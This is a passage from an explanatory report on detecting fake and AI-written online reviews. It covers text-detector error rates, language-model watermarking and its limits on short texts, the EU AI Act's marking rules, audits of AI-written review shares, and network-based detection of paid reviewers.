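| 1% | 9,700 | 74% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 36% |

In a test with equal numbers of human and machine-written reviews, the detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate would have a precision of 95 per cent and an F1 of 92 per cent. On the site, its F1 would be only 51 per cent.

At the error rates measured on the short Amazon reviews, Pangram's precision on this site would be about 62 per cent and GPTZero's about 49 per cent. These estimates are uncertain because they depend on few human-written reviews. If Pangram's true false positive rate were 0.5 per cent, its precision would be 86 per cent. A tester needs thousands of human-written reviews, ideally from the site where the detector will run, to tell a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. In Janga and Zhan's tests, one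 method, using a single cut-off for 50-token passages, had a false positive rate of 13 per cent on Wikipedia and less than 1 per cent on news.

Detectors may also misjudge some writers more often than others. Janga and Zhan cite earlier research showing that detectors flag English by non-native speakers as machine-written. A customer who writes her own review in her second language could therefore be more likely than a native speaker to have it removed.

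A precision of 74 per cent might be good enough for choosing which accounts to investigate first. It is a poor basis for deleting reviews automatically, because about one deletion in four would remove a review written by a person.

### Whether the experience was real

Even a detector that identified machine-written text perfectly would be poor at finding fake reviews. Suppose that 100,000 of the million reviews are fake, in line with the one-in-ten estimate, and that half of the 30,000 machine-written reviews are fake. The detector would flag those 15,000 fakes, along with 15,000 reviews by real customers who had AI help with the writing. It would miss the other 85,000 fakes because people wrote them.

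Many of those people would have bought the product, as the Facebook recruits who got refunds did. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* notes that reviews from such recruits look more authentic than fake. The evidence against them is the recruitment post, the refund and the pattern of accounts, none of which appears in the review.

Software trained on known fakes, like Ott and colleagues' program, can detect habits that fakers happen to share, but it can't check whether a review is true. Suppose two people review a kettle with the words "The lid sticks after a month". One has owned the kettle for a month, and the other has never seen it. Any detector that uses only the wording must give both reviews the same score.

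## Watermarks in generated text and why short reviews are hard to mark

A watermark is added deliberately, unlike the accidental habits that text detectors look for. Its false positive rate therefore depends mostly on arithmetic, and much less on how closely machine writing resembles human writing. The same arithmetic makes short texts harder to mark reliably.

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described one of the simplest methods. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before each draw, the watermarking software feeds a secret key and the previous token into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model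 draws as usual. Because the split depends on the previous token, the same token can be green in one place and red in another.

Suppose a review so far reads "The kettle is very", and the model gives "quiet" and "fast" a 50 per cent chance each of coming next. If only "quiet" is green, a bonus of 2, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example, raises its chance to 88 per cent. But after "Barack", the model is almost certain to write "Obama" whether or not that word is green, so the word carries hardly any of the watermark.

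The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the split at each token and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who writes without the key should hit the green list about as often as chance predicts. The test statistic measures the excess:

**z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)**

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, which is also the share of green tokens expected by chance. A z of 3 means the green count is three standard deviations above its expected value.

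### Forty-five tokens and two hundred

Suppose γ is 0.5 and marked text is 70 per cent green. A 45-token review (about 34 words) then averages 31.5 green tokens, compared with 22.5 by chance. The standard deviation is 3.35, so z is about 2.7. A 200-token text averages 140 green tokens, compared with 100 by chance, and z is about 5.7. The mark is equally strong in both texts, but z grows with the square root of the length.

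If a site flagged every review with a z above 2.7, it would wrongly flag about 3,500 of every million honest reviews that customers wrote themselves. It would also miss half of the marked 45-token reviews, because 2.7 is their average z. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which makes false flags very rare but misses most short marked reviews.

| Threshold | Unmarked reviews flagged per million | Marked 45-token reviews caught | Marked 200-token texts caught |
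|---|---|---|---|
| z above 2.7 | about 3,500 | 51% | over 99% |
| z above 4 | about 32 | 9% | 96% |

A stronger watermark would make short reviews easier to detect. In one test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token passages were about 80 per cent green, and 98.4 per cent had a z-score above 4. At that share of green tokens, even a 45-token review would score 4 on average. But a bigger bonus pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise choose. The test also used a small model from 2022 writing news-like text. A broker's prompt may fix the product name, features and star rating, which leaves the model fewer free choices.

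The formula also assumes that tokens are independent, but reviewers use many of the same phrases. If "recommend" is green after "highly", it is green in every review that contains "highly recommend". Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated pair only once within a text, but that doesn't help when thousands of short reviews each use the phrase once. Before relying on the 3,500 figure, a site would need to test the detector on its own reviews from before language models were common.

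### Google's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, which Google built for its Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text uses the key and the previous four tokens, so only longer stock phrases cause the same problem.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of adding a bonus. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, the key assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher number wins, with ties settled at random. The final winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The detector recreates the zeros and ones for a finished text and averages them.

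One round with two candidates shows why this need not distort the writing. Suppose the model would write "quiet" 60 per cent of the time and "silent" 40 per cent. If the key gives "silent" a 1 and "quiet" a 0, "silent" wins unless both candidates are "quiet", so its chance rises to 64 per cent. If the key does the opposite, the chance falls to 16 per cent. If both words get the same number, whether 0 or 1, it stays at 40 per cent. These four combinations are equally likely, so the average chance of "silent" is exactly 40 per cent, the same as without the watermark.

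The winning word has a value of 1 in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. If the model were 98 per cent sure of "quiet", the figure would be 51 per cent. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Text from such models may therefore be harder to mark.

In a live test, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared users' feedback on about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, and both differences could be due to chance. The test showed that users didn't mind the watermark, but it did not measure how well a detector recognises short texts that people have copied to other sites.

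Google then turned the watermark on in Gemini and released the code for other developers. Early coverage seems to have left out the Gemini 1.5 API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports no reliable evidence of a mark there, which matches Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website marked text. A review-writing service built on that API would therefore probably have produced unmarked reviews.

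### Deployment and tests since then

Research on short texts has continued, though "short" often means much longer than a review. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) includes tests on passages of 4 to 20 tokens and calls marking short text "inherently more challenging" than marking long text. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) set out to include short texts in its tests, but its shortest passages have 300 tokens, more than six times the length of the review above.

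In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would also mark text from its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text and that detection doesn't work well on small samples. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text marks for its newest models and many older ones, including when they are used through the API and cloud partners, which closes most of the gap that Gemini once had.

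Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Watermarking affected prose quality no more than changing the random seed did. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 39 per cent of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400.

They did not report a result for 45 tokens. If the score grows with the square root of length, their figures imply that the detector would catch roughly 7 to 9 per cent of machine-written reviews that short. On a site with a million reviews, 30,000 of them machine-written, it would correctly flag about 2,400 and wrongly flag 9,700, so about 20 per cent of its flags would be correct. This estimate favours the detector by assuming that every machine-written review carries this watermark. However, a trained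 detector might do better than the simple average they used, and companies may use stronger watermark settings than the public default.

Outsiders can't easily check watermark claims. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) audited Claude without the key and found a pattern in one model that could have come from a watermark, but the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed beforehand. Anthropic has not disclosed the watermark settings. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that one public version of SynthID-Text recognised only a minority of its own marked texts and wrongly flagged some human ones, including a standard typing-test sentence. These results are a reason to ask for measured error rates before treating a mark as proof, though neither study tested the private detectors at Google and Anthropic.

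Rewording also weakens these marks, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. They add that watermarking is hard to enforce on open-weight models, because whoever runs a copy controls how it picks words. A broker who wants unmarked text can therefore get it, while most customers will use whatever chatbot they have.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act made marking mandatory. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that, under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. According to the text of the article reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers' solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible",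 taking account of cost and the limits of each type of content. This requirement does not apply when a system assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied.

The duty now covers both old and new systems, but its start date depended on when a system reached the market. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 have had to comply from that day. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave older systems until 2 December 2026.

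The Commission's guidelines exclude source code and "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters" from the marking duty. A review of several sentences seems to be more than that, so the duty probably covers it. But even if a provider marks a 30-word review as the law intends, the watermark may be too weak to detect.

A related code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary, sets out practical steps for complying. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the code accepts watermarking as one way of marking content and commits signatories to providing detection systems. About 190 organisations have signed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but signing does not show how well a company marks text. OpenAI had earlier built a text watermark but withheld it,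 partly because even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at scale.

Each company that watermarks text uses its own method and keys, and the code doesn't create a shared detector. A review site would have to send each review to every provider. If it used ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, it would wrongly flag nearly 10 per cent of human-written reviews.

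Article 50(2) puts the marking duty on the company that provides the AI system, not on a broker who posts the text or a site that publishes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, those who use AI systems must label AI text only if it concerns matters of public interest and has had no human review or editorial control. Few reviews of a product such as a kettle would need a label. Consumer law determines whether a broker may post a fake review at all.

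### What a mark would tell a review site

A review site might not be able to check for watermarks. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar organisations. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output, but review sites aren't among the groups listed.

If a site did get access, a mark would show that a language model had probably chosen many of the words, but not whether the reviewer had the experience described. The man with the vacuum cleaner let a model choose most of his words, so his honest review may be as strongly marked as a broker's fake one. If a customer writes a review in Polish and has Claude translate it, the whole text is marked because Claude chooses every word of the translation. If she writes in English and asks Claude only to correct the grammar, it may change too few words for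 the mark to be detected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same issue for press releases that people draft and Claude cleans up.

A site can conclude even less from the absence of a mark, because the review may be too short to carry a detectable one, or may come from a person, an unmarked model or a provider whose key the site doesn't have.

People with no reason to avoid watermarks are the most likely to leave them. On the site with a million reviews, 100,000 of them fake, a perfect text detector would flag 15,000 honest reviews and 15,000 fakes. If honest customers all use marked models but four-fifths of the brokers' machine-written reviews carry no mark, a perfect watermark detector would flag the same 15,000 honest reviews but only 3,000 fakes. Only 17 per cent of the flagged reviews would then be fake, not far above the 10 per cent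 on the site as a whole, and the detector would miss 97 per cent of the fakes. Deleting marked reviews would mostly remove those of honest customers who had help with their writing.

Watermarks might be more useful for groups of reviews than for single ones. A site could combine all fifty reviews of one garage door firm, which at 45 tokens each make a text of 2,250 tokens. At the strength that Nemecek and colleagues measured, a single marked review would score only about 0.9 standard deviations above chance on average. All fifty together would score 6 or more standard deviations above chance if they all carried the same provider's mark, but only about 2 if a third did. A high score would be odd for a local firm whose customers supposedly wrote their reviews separately. It could also have an innocent cause, such as foreign guests translating their hotel reviews, so the site would still need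 to check the accounts and bookings behind the reviews.

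## Measurements of AI-written text in published reviews

Review sites can't yet check most reviews for a watermark, so estimates of how much review text is AI-written come mainly from text detectors. Researchers and detection companies run this software on published reviews and count how many it flags. A study of Trustpilot instead looked for changes in ratings just after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices.

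### From flagged reviews to machine-written ones

In July 2025 Pangram, which sells software that detects AI-written text, tested 30,000 reviews from the front review pages of 500 best-selling Amazon products. Its software flagged 909 of them, or 3 per cent, as AI-written. Spero, Pangram's chief executive, published the result without an error rate.

As with Yelp's filter, the flagged share depends partly on the software's errors. A standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, allows for them:

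**True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)**

The detection rate is the share of machine-written reviews that the detector flags. If Pangram's detector catches 90 per cent of them and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the true share is 0.02 ÷ 0.89, or about 2.2 per cent. Roughly a third of the flagged reviews would then be human-written. The answer depends heavily on the false positive rate:

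| False positive rate | True share if 3% are flagged and the detection rate is 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 3% | 0% |

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports the lowest rate in the table, for a version of Pangram released in May 2026 and tested on more than 560,000 texts of many kinds. Jabarian and Imas measured 1.9 per cent with an earlier version on Amazon reviews of fewer than 50 words. Front-page reviews are probably longer than that, so the rate in Pangram's audit may well have been lower. Spero told ABC News that some AI-written reviews had reached the top of Amazon's results because they were so detailed. If that is common, AI-written reviews make up a larger share of the front pages than of the rest of the site.

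The best way to find a detector's false positive rate is to run it on similar texts that predate language models capable of writing them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested six detectors this way on old web pages and measured errors separately by text length. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) provide a simpler version of this test for reviews in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*. They ran a commercial detector, ZeroGPT, on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera, photo and video products. Both samples include reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

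On Yelp, ZeroGPT flagged about 1.5 per cent of reviews before the release, 3.5 per cent at a peak in early 2023 and 2.3 per cent that July. On Amazon, the flagged share rose from about 3 to 6 per cent. Nearly all flags from before the release must be mistakes, so the share flagged then serves as the false positive rate. Assuming ZeroGPT detects 90 per cent of machine-written reviews, their true share in mid-2023 was about 0.9 per cent on Yelp and 3.4 per cent on Amazon. If it detected only half, the shares would be 1.6 and 6.4 per cent.

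ZeroGPT advertises a false positive rate of 1 to 2 per cent. Assuming a rate of 1 per cent would have put the estimated share of Amazon reviews written by AI at 5.6 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent.

*Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) shows how uncertain an estimate can be without a check on older reviews. Gambetti and Han had GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, write 12,000 reviews based on real ones by Yelp's "elite" members, then trained a detector to tell the two sets apart. Of 131,266 reviews that ordinary members had posted about New York restaurants since 2021, the detector flagged 8.48 per cent, or 0.10 per cent with the strictest cut-off.

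The detector's precision and recall on the test data imply a false positive rate of about 4.2 per cent. Correcting for this would lower the estimated share of machine-written reviews from 8.48 per cent to 4.7. Even that is probably too high, because short texts often produce more false alarms. The human-written reviews in the test data averaged about 140 words, while the flagged reviews by ordinary members were only about 195 characters long, going by the paper's estimates of reading time. If the detector wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary members' reviews, it may have found no machine-written ones. Gambetti and Han had older Yelp reviews on which they could have measured the false positive rate, but left them out because GPT-3 didn't exist when people wrote them.

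### Bigger claims from detection companies

The Transparency Company, which makes software for detecting fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. Its *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* classifies nearly 14 per cent of them as highly suspicious or likely fake. ABC News reports that the company was highly confident that 2.3 million, about 3 per cent, were partly or entirely AI-generated.

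Even if all 2.3 million of those reviews were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 10 million suspected fakes, and people would have written the rest.

The company's software is proprietary and uses more than 190 metrics, according to Near Media's podcast *Review Fraud & Its Economic Impact*, which the company sponsors. None of these accounts gives an error rate. Counting "partly" AI-generated reviews also makes mistakes more likely. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that Pangram and GPTZero both had much higher false positive rates when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use.

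The press release also says that AI-generated reviews had grown by 80 per cent a month since June 2023. This is hard to believe. At that rate, they would have increased more than 20,000-fold by November 2024. A total of 2.3 million would mean only about 47 in the first month, yet the company told ABC News that they began to appear "in large numbers" in mid-2023. In an interview for *Fake AI Reviews Are Ruining Google. What Can We Do?* (Ellis, 2025), the company's founder, Curtis Boyd, predicted that AI-assisted reviews could outnumber human-written ones by the end of 2026 if growth continued. None of the audits described here covers 2026, so they cannot test this forecast, but the growth rate is a poor basis for it.

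An estimate for American law firms is much higher and harder to dismiss. Law360's *'Here Is The Revised Review'* reports that Originality.ai, another company that sells a detector, judged 34.4 per cent of the firms' reviews from early 2025 to be likely AI-written and found a rise of 1,586 per cent since ChatGPT's launch. If that rise is in the share of reviews, the share started at about 2 per cent. Even if all of those early detections were false positives, the same error rate would explain very little of the 34.4 per cent.

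Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on news articles, but by far less than the tenfold gap between law firm and Amazon reviews. People may be more likely to use a chatbot to polish praise for a lawyer than a complaint about a camera, and law firms may supply drafts. Originality.ai's detector may also have become worse at recognising formal human writing as styles changed. An independent test on dated reviews would help distinguish between these explanations.

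DoubleVerify, which sells protection against advertising fraud, reports in *The Hidden Threat of AI-Powered Fake App Reviews* (2025) that it found more than three times as many apps with AI-written fake reviews in 2024 as in the same period of 2023. Fortune (2024) covered the findings a year before the post's current date. The company doesn't say how many apps it examined or how often it makes mistakes, so it may have found more apps partly because it searched harder.

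DoubleVerify also found that half of the reviews of one smart TV streaming app were fake. Supposedly different users wrote in an identical style, and some five-star ratings came with comments such as "not quite there yet". Some app reviews included a chatbot's apology that it was an AI language model. These signs are better evidence of fraud than a text detector's score because several of them point to coordination, but one suspicious app can't show how common fake reviews are.

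The evidence is most consistent with AI having written a few per cent of reviews on large general sites between 2023 and 2025. The share is probably higher now that many more people use language models.

### Praise in the flagged reviews

In Pangram's Amazon sample, 74 per cent of flagged reviews gave five stars, compared with 59 per cent of the others, and 10 per cent gave one star, compared with 22 per cent of the others. False positives probably make these gaps look smaller than they are. If a third of the flagged reviews were human-written and had the same ratings as other human reviews, about 81 per cent of the machine-written ones would have five stars.

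This pattern could come from sellers buying praise or from satisfied customers who wanted help with the wording. Pangram found a verified purchase badge on 93 per cent of the flagged reviews, which fits both explanations because sellers who buy reviews often have the reviewer make a real purchase and then refund it.

Gambetti and Han's flagged reviews also had ratings 0.43 stars higher, but many of them may be short, cheerful reviews written by people. Knight and colleagues found similar star ratings among flagged and unflagged reviews, which is weak evidence against the idea that machine-written reviews are more positive. If ZeroGPT's false positive rate stayed at its earlier level, people wrote around two-thirds of the flagged reviews in each sample, so the two groups would have similar ratings even if those of machine-written reviews were different.

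### Ratings after OpenAI's announcements

Lerman and colleagues used ratings rather than detectors to look for AI-written fake reviews. They reasoned that if businesses use language models to write them, ratings should shift when the models suddenly get better or cheaper. Their data contain 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. They picked ten dates on which OpenAI released a model, cut a price or did both, and compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. These windows contain about 2.8 million reviews.

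Ratings can change from week to week for many reasons, so the researchers used verified reviews, which should be harder to fake, as a comparison. About 60 per cent of the reviews were verified.

This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose verified reviews average 4.20 stars in the week before a release and 4.21 in the week after, while unverified reviews go from 3.20 to 3.19. Verified reviews rose by 0.01 stars, and unverified reviews presumably would have too if nothing else had affected them. Unverified reviews fell by 0.01 instead, so the estimated effect is −0.02 stars.

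The method works only if the ratings in the two kinds of review would have moved in parallel without the event. Nobody can observe that directly, but Lerman and colleagues found no sign that the ratings were already moving apart in the week before each event.

After the events, unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The one-star share rose by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share fell by 0.46. The shares of two-, three- and four-star reviews showed no clear change. The drop in ratings was largest three to five days after an event and then faded.

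These effects are small. There were roughly 560,000 unverified reviews in the ten weeks after the events, and 0.34 per cent of that is about 1,900. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the estimate gives a company with one review on a given day as much weight as a company with fifty.

The next table shows the average change over the seven days after each event.

| Date | OpenAI's announcement | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) |
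|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | Price cut, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.018 | +0.11 |
| 13 June 2023 | Price cut, GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.004 | −0.17 |
| 6 November 2023 | Price cut and release of GPT-4 Turbo | −0.006 | +0.11 |
| 24 January 2024 | Price cut and release of a model that can't write text | −0.007 | −0.04 |
| 13 May 2024 | Release of GPT-4o | −0.039 | +0.99 |
| 18 July 2024 | Release of GPT-4o mini | −0.012 | −0.04 |
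| 9 August 2024 | Price cut, GPT-4o | −0.012 | +0.17 |
| 12 September 2024 | Release of o1-mini | −0.036 | +1.03 |
| 30 October 2024 | Price cut, a realtime model | +0.019 | −0.37 |
| 18 December 2024 | Release of GPT-4o mini realtime | −0.036 | +1.11 |

Ratings fell after all four dates that had only a release, by 0.032 stars when Lerman and colleagues pooled those dates. After the four dates with only a price cut, ratings fell twice and rose twice, and the pooled change of −0.005 stars was well within the range of chance. The change after the two dates with both a release and a price cut was also well within that range.

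Reassuringly, no single event drives the result, but the evidence is much weaker than the study's millions of reviews suggest. Its margins of error assume that unexpected changes at one company are independent of those at another. Anything that affects unverified reviews across the whole site in a given week breaks that assumption, and the table covers only ten weeks. Treating each week as one observation gives an average drop of 0.014 stars, about 2.4 times its standard error, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

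### Attacks on rivals and other explanations

Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses used the new models to attack competitors. They argue that a business is harder to identify when it attacks a rival than when it praises itself. A convincing complaint also needs plausible detail, so better models may help more with attacks than with praise. These arguments are reasonable, but the data don't identify who wrote any review.

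Unhappy customers could produce the same drop by using AI to write honest complaints. Companies tend to invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, according to the paper, so many complaints are unverified. A better chatbot that made complaining easier would therefore lower unverified ratings most. This could also explain the difference between releases and price cuts, because ordinary customers notice a new model in ChatGPT but don't pay the prices in the study, which apply to software developers. It doesn't explain the December release, though, because OpenAI offered that model only to developers.

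Filtering could also explain the increase in negativity, because the data contain only reviews that survived Trustpilot's moderation. If a release led to many machine-written positive reviews and the site responded by removing more five-star reviews, including some honest ones, the remaining reviews would look more negative even if nobody had posted fake negative ones.

The two changes in star shares can help distinguish added one-star reviews from removed five-star reviews. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 unverified reviews, 520 with five stars and 390 with one, adding nine one-star reviews would raise the one-star share by 0.54 percentage points and lower the five-star share by 0.46. Removing nine five-star reviews instead would raise the one-star share by 0.35 points and lower the five-star share by 0.44.

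The second result is closer to the changes on Trustpilot. Adding only one-star reviews can't lower the five-star share by more than it raises the one-star share. In the estimates, however, the five-star share fell by more than the one-star share rose, both overall and after releases alone. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it doesn't rule out attacks, but the results fit missing positive reviews at least as well.

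The number of one-star reviews would be a more direct test, since attacks should increase it. Unverified one-star reviews became slightly less common relative to verified reviews after the events. But the two groups were already diverging, so this comparison isn't reliable evidence for or against attacks.

Lerman and colleagues doubt the filtering explanation because the drop was concentrated among companies with the fewest and the most reviews, whereas a general change in moderation should affect all companies. They divided companies with at least 50 reviews into four equal groups by number of reviews. From the fewest reviews to the most, the changes were −0.035, −0.013, +0.005 and −0.022 stars. Only the last is clearly different from zero, so the pattern by size is uncertain. Also, moderation software that reacts to suspicious activity wouldn't affect all companies equally.

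Other events may also have coincided with OpenAI's announcements. The week after the December release ran up to Christmas, when late parcels prompt many complaints. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers at airlines, banks and shops around the world. Comparing each company's verified and unverified reviews controls for disruptions that affect both kinds equally, but not for those that mainly produce unverified complaints. The July drop was the smallest of the four that followed releases, so the outage can't explain the overall result. Repeating the analysis around hundreds of random dates would show how often ordinary weeks produce a drop this large.

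Lerman and colleagues expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another more, but found no change in the similarity or length of reviews. Their tests would probably miss an effect this small, however. If 0.34 per cent of reviews became 60 words longer, the average length would rise by only 0.2 words, which is within the margin of error.

The Trustpilot study therefore gives moderate evidence that something made unverified reviews more negative after model releases, but weak evidence that the cause was businesses attacking their rivals. The paper describes its effects as a lower bound on AI activity, but this is true only if AI-written reviews caused those effects.

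Pangram's finding of mostly positive AI-written reviews doesn't contradict this. Pangram measured the ratings of flagged reviews at one time, while Lerman and colleagues measured a brief change around particular dates. The sites also differ in that an attacker who wants a verified badge on Amazon has to buy the rival's product, while an unverified Trustpilot review requires no purchase. Machine-written reviews could be mostly positive on both sites and still include more attacks on Trustpilot after a release. For now, the evidence that AI-written reviews lean towards praise is stronger.

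### Weak signs of review bursts

More fake reviews should also mean more reviews in total, but Lerman and colleagues could not test this well because the numbers of verified and unverified reviews were already following different trends before the events.

They looked instead for bursts, meaning days when one company received an unusual number of reviews of one kind. Across all ten events, bursts of fewer than 20 unverified reviews became very slightly rarer, but the result was only marginally significant. After releases alone, bursts of 20 to 99 reviews became more common by 0.011 percentage points, or about one extra burst for every 9,000 combinations of company and day. In a day-by-day analysis, bursts peaked around the third day, as they might in a quick, coordinated campaign.

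The results for individual dates are much less convincing. For seven of the ten dates, verified and unverified reviews were already diverging on this measure before the announcement. Nearly all of the average increase after releases came from May and December, and December's window included the run-up to Christmas. A company can also cause a burst of reviews by emailing thousands of customers for feedback.

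### What the price cuts imply about the cost of text

If the price of text limited how many fake reviews people posted, price cuts should have increased the number. Lerman and colleagues conclude that better models matter more than cheaper ones, which fits the cost formula. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4o in August 2024, the cost of generating a 44-token review fell from about $0.00066 to $0.00044, which saved a broker 22 cents per thousand reviews.

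The differences between releases support the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini was by far the cheapest of the new text models, while GPT-4o and o1-mini cost at least 20 times as much per token of output. Yet the drop after GPT-4o mini's release was about a third as large as the drops after the other two.

Still, the study is a weak test of the effect of price. The June 2023 cut lowered the price of processing a prompt but not the price of generating text. The October 2024 cut applied to a model mainly for live voice conversations. The March 2023 cut coincided with OpenAI first letting developers build ChatGPT's model into their own software, so it was arguably a release as well. That leaves August 2024 as the only unambiguous cut in the price of generating text. Even with all four dates pooled, the margin of error runs from a drop of 0.020 stars to a rise of 0.011, so an effect as large as the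 study's overall average remains possible.

All ten events also came after the largest saving, which came from replacing paid writers with language models. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo could write a review for about a hundredth of a cent, so further cuts could save a broker almost nothing. The events' apparent lack of effect is therefore weak evidence of what happened when brokers first made that switch.

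## Platform records: behavioural detection and purchase verification

Running accounts, posting reviews and buying products all leave records that a platform can check without reading the review. Amazon says its software examines data such as links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. If the software identifies a review as fake with high confidence, Amazon blocks or removes it. If the evidence is weaker, human investigators look for more before Amazon acts.

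### Signals outside the text

The simplest clues are an account's age and history. A week-old account that has reviewed one plumber is more suspicious than one with ten years of restaurant reviews. But honest reviewers also start with a first review. More than 23 million people wrote their first Trustpilot review in 2025, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). That is about one for every three reviews submitted that year, so a site that rejected newcomers would lose many honest customers.

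A sudden burst of reviews can be a sign of a fake-review campaign, but it can also follow a newsletter or a viral video. In 2025 Yelp placed more than 1,190 alerts on the pages of businesses that had attracted public attention and then a rush of reviews from people with no first-hand experience. Such a rush can happen without anyone paying for reviews. *Co-bursting*, in which the same accounts review the same set of products within a short time, is less likely to have an innocent explanation. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection* describes research that used this pattern to find fake reviewers.

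Accounts that share a device or an internet address may belong to one person. In 2025, Yelp placed 363 alerts after finding many suspicious positive reviews from a single address, or reviews by people who might belong to a group that trades reviews. A shared address doesn't prove that one person wrote the reviews, since all the guests on a hotel's Wi-Fi may have the same one.

### Finding products through their reviewers

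The links between reviewers and products are harder to disguise. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, tested how much these links reveal. They used the roughly 1,500 Amazon products and 2,714 competing products from the Facebook recruitment study, so they knew which sellers had been recruiting reviewers.

They built a network in which two products are connected if at least one person reviewed both. Sellers who recruit in the same Facebook groups get reviews from the same people, so their products should be connected unusually often. Suppose 1,500 products have 20 reviews each. If the reviewers were a random sample of 6.1 million customers, the average product would share a reviewer with only 0.1 of the others. If every seller recruited from the same group of 16,000 members, the average product would share reviewers with about 37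 others. Real customers don't choose products at random, since somebody who buys a kettle may well buy a toaster too, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, which shows how often a product's neighbours in the network are also connected to each other. If a kettle shares reviewers with four other products, those four form six pairs. If five of the pairs also share reviewers, the kettle's coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. Eigenvector centrality was the second most useful measure, and it is high for a product that shares reviewers with other well-connected products.

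He and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80 per cent of the products and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with different kinds of information.

| Information used | Accuracy | Products with recruited reviewers caught | Competing products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All network measures | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| The two best network measures | 81.2% | 78.7% | 16.8% |
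| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything combined | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Two measures of a product's position in the network did about as well as a long list of measures of its ratings and timing. The paper recommends the network model to platforms that want to avoid false positives, but that model did worse on false positives than the models based on words or metadata.

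The table's error rates would be a problem across a whole marketplace. About 84 per cent of the combined model's flags were correct in the test, where about 43 per cent of products had recruited reviewers. If only 5 per cent of products had recruited reviewers, 27 per cent of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the comparison products were close competitors and some of their sellers may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing. The researchers also sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters and ran the trained model on them. Two clusters, with 3.4 per cent of the products, contained about 70 per cent of those the model flagged. The model must therefore have flagged fewer than 5 per cent of the whole category, and its false positive rate can't have been much higher than that. But nobody knew which sellers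 in the category had bought reviews, and both the clusters and the model relied on network measures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What perfect text and AI agents change

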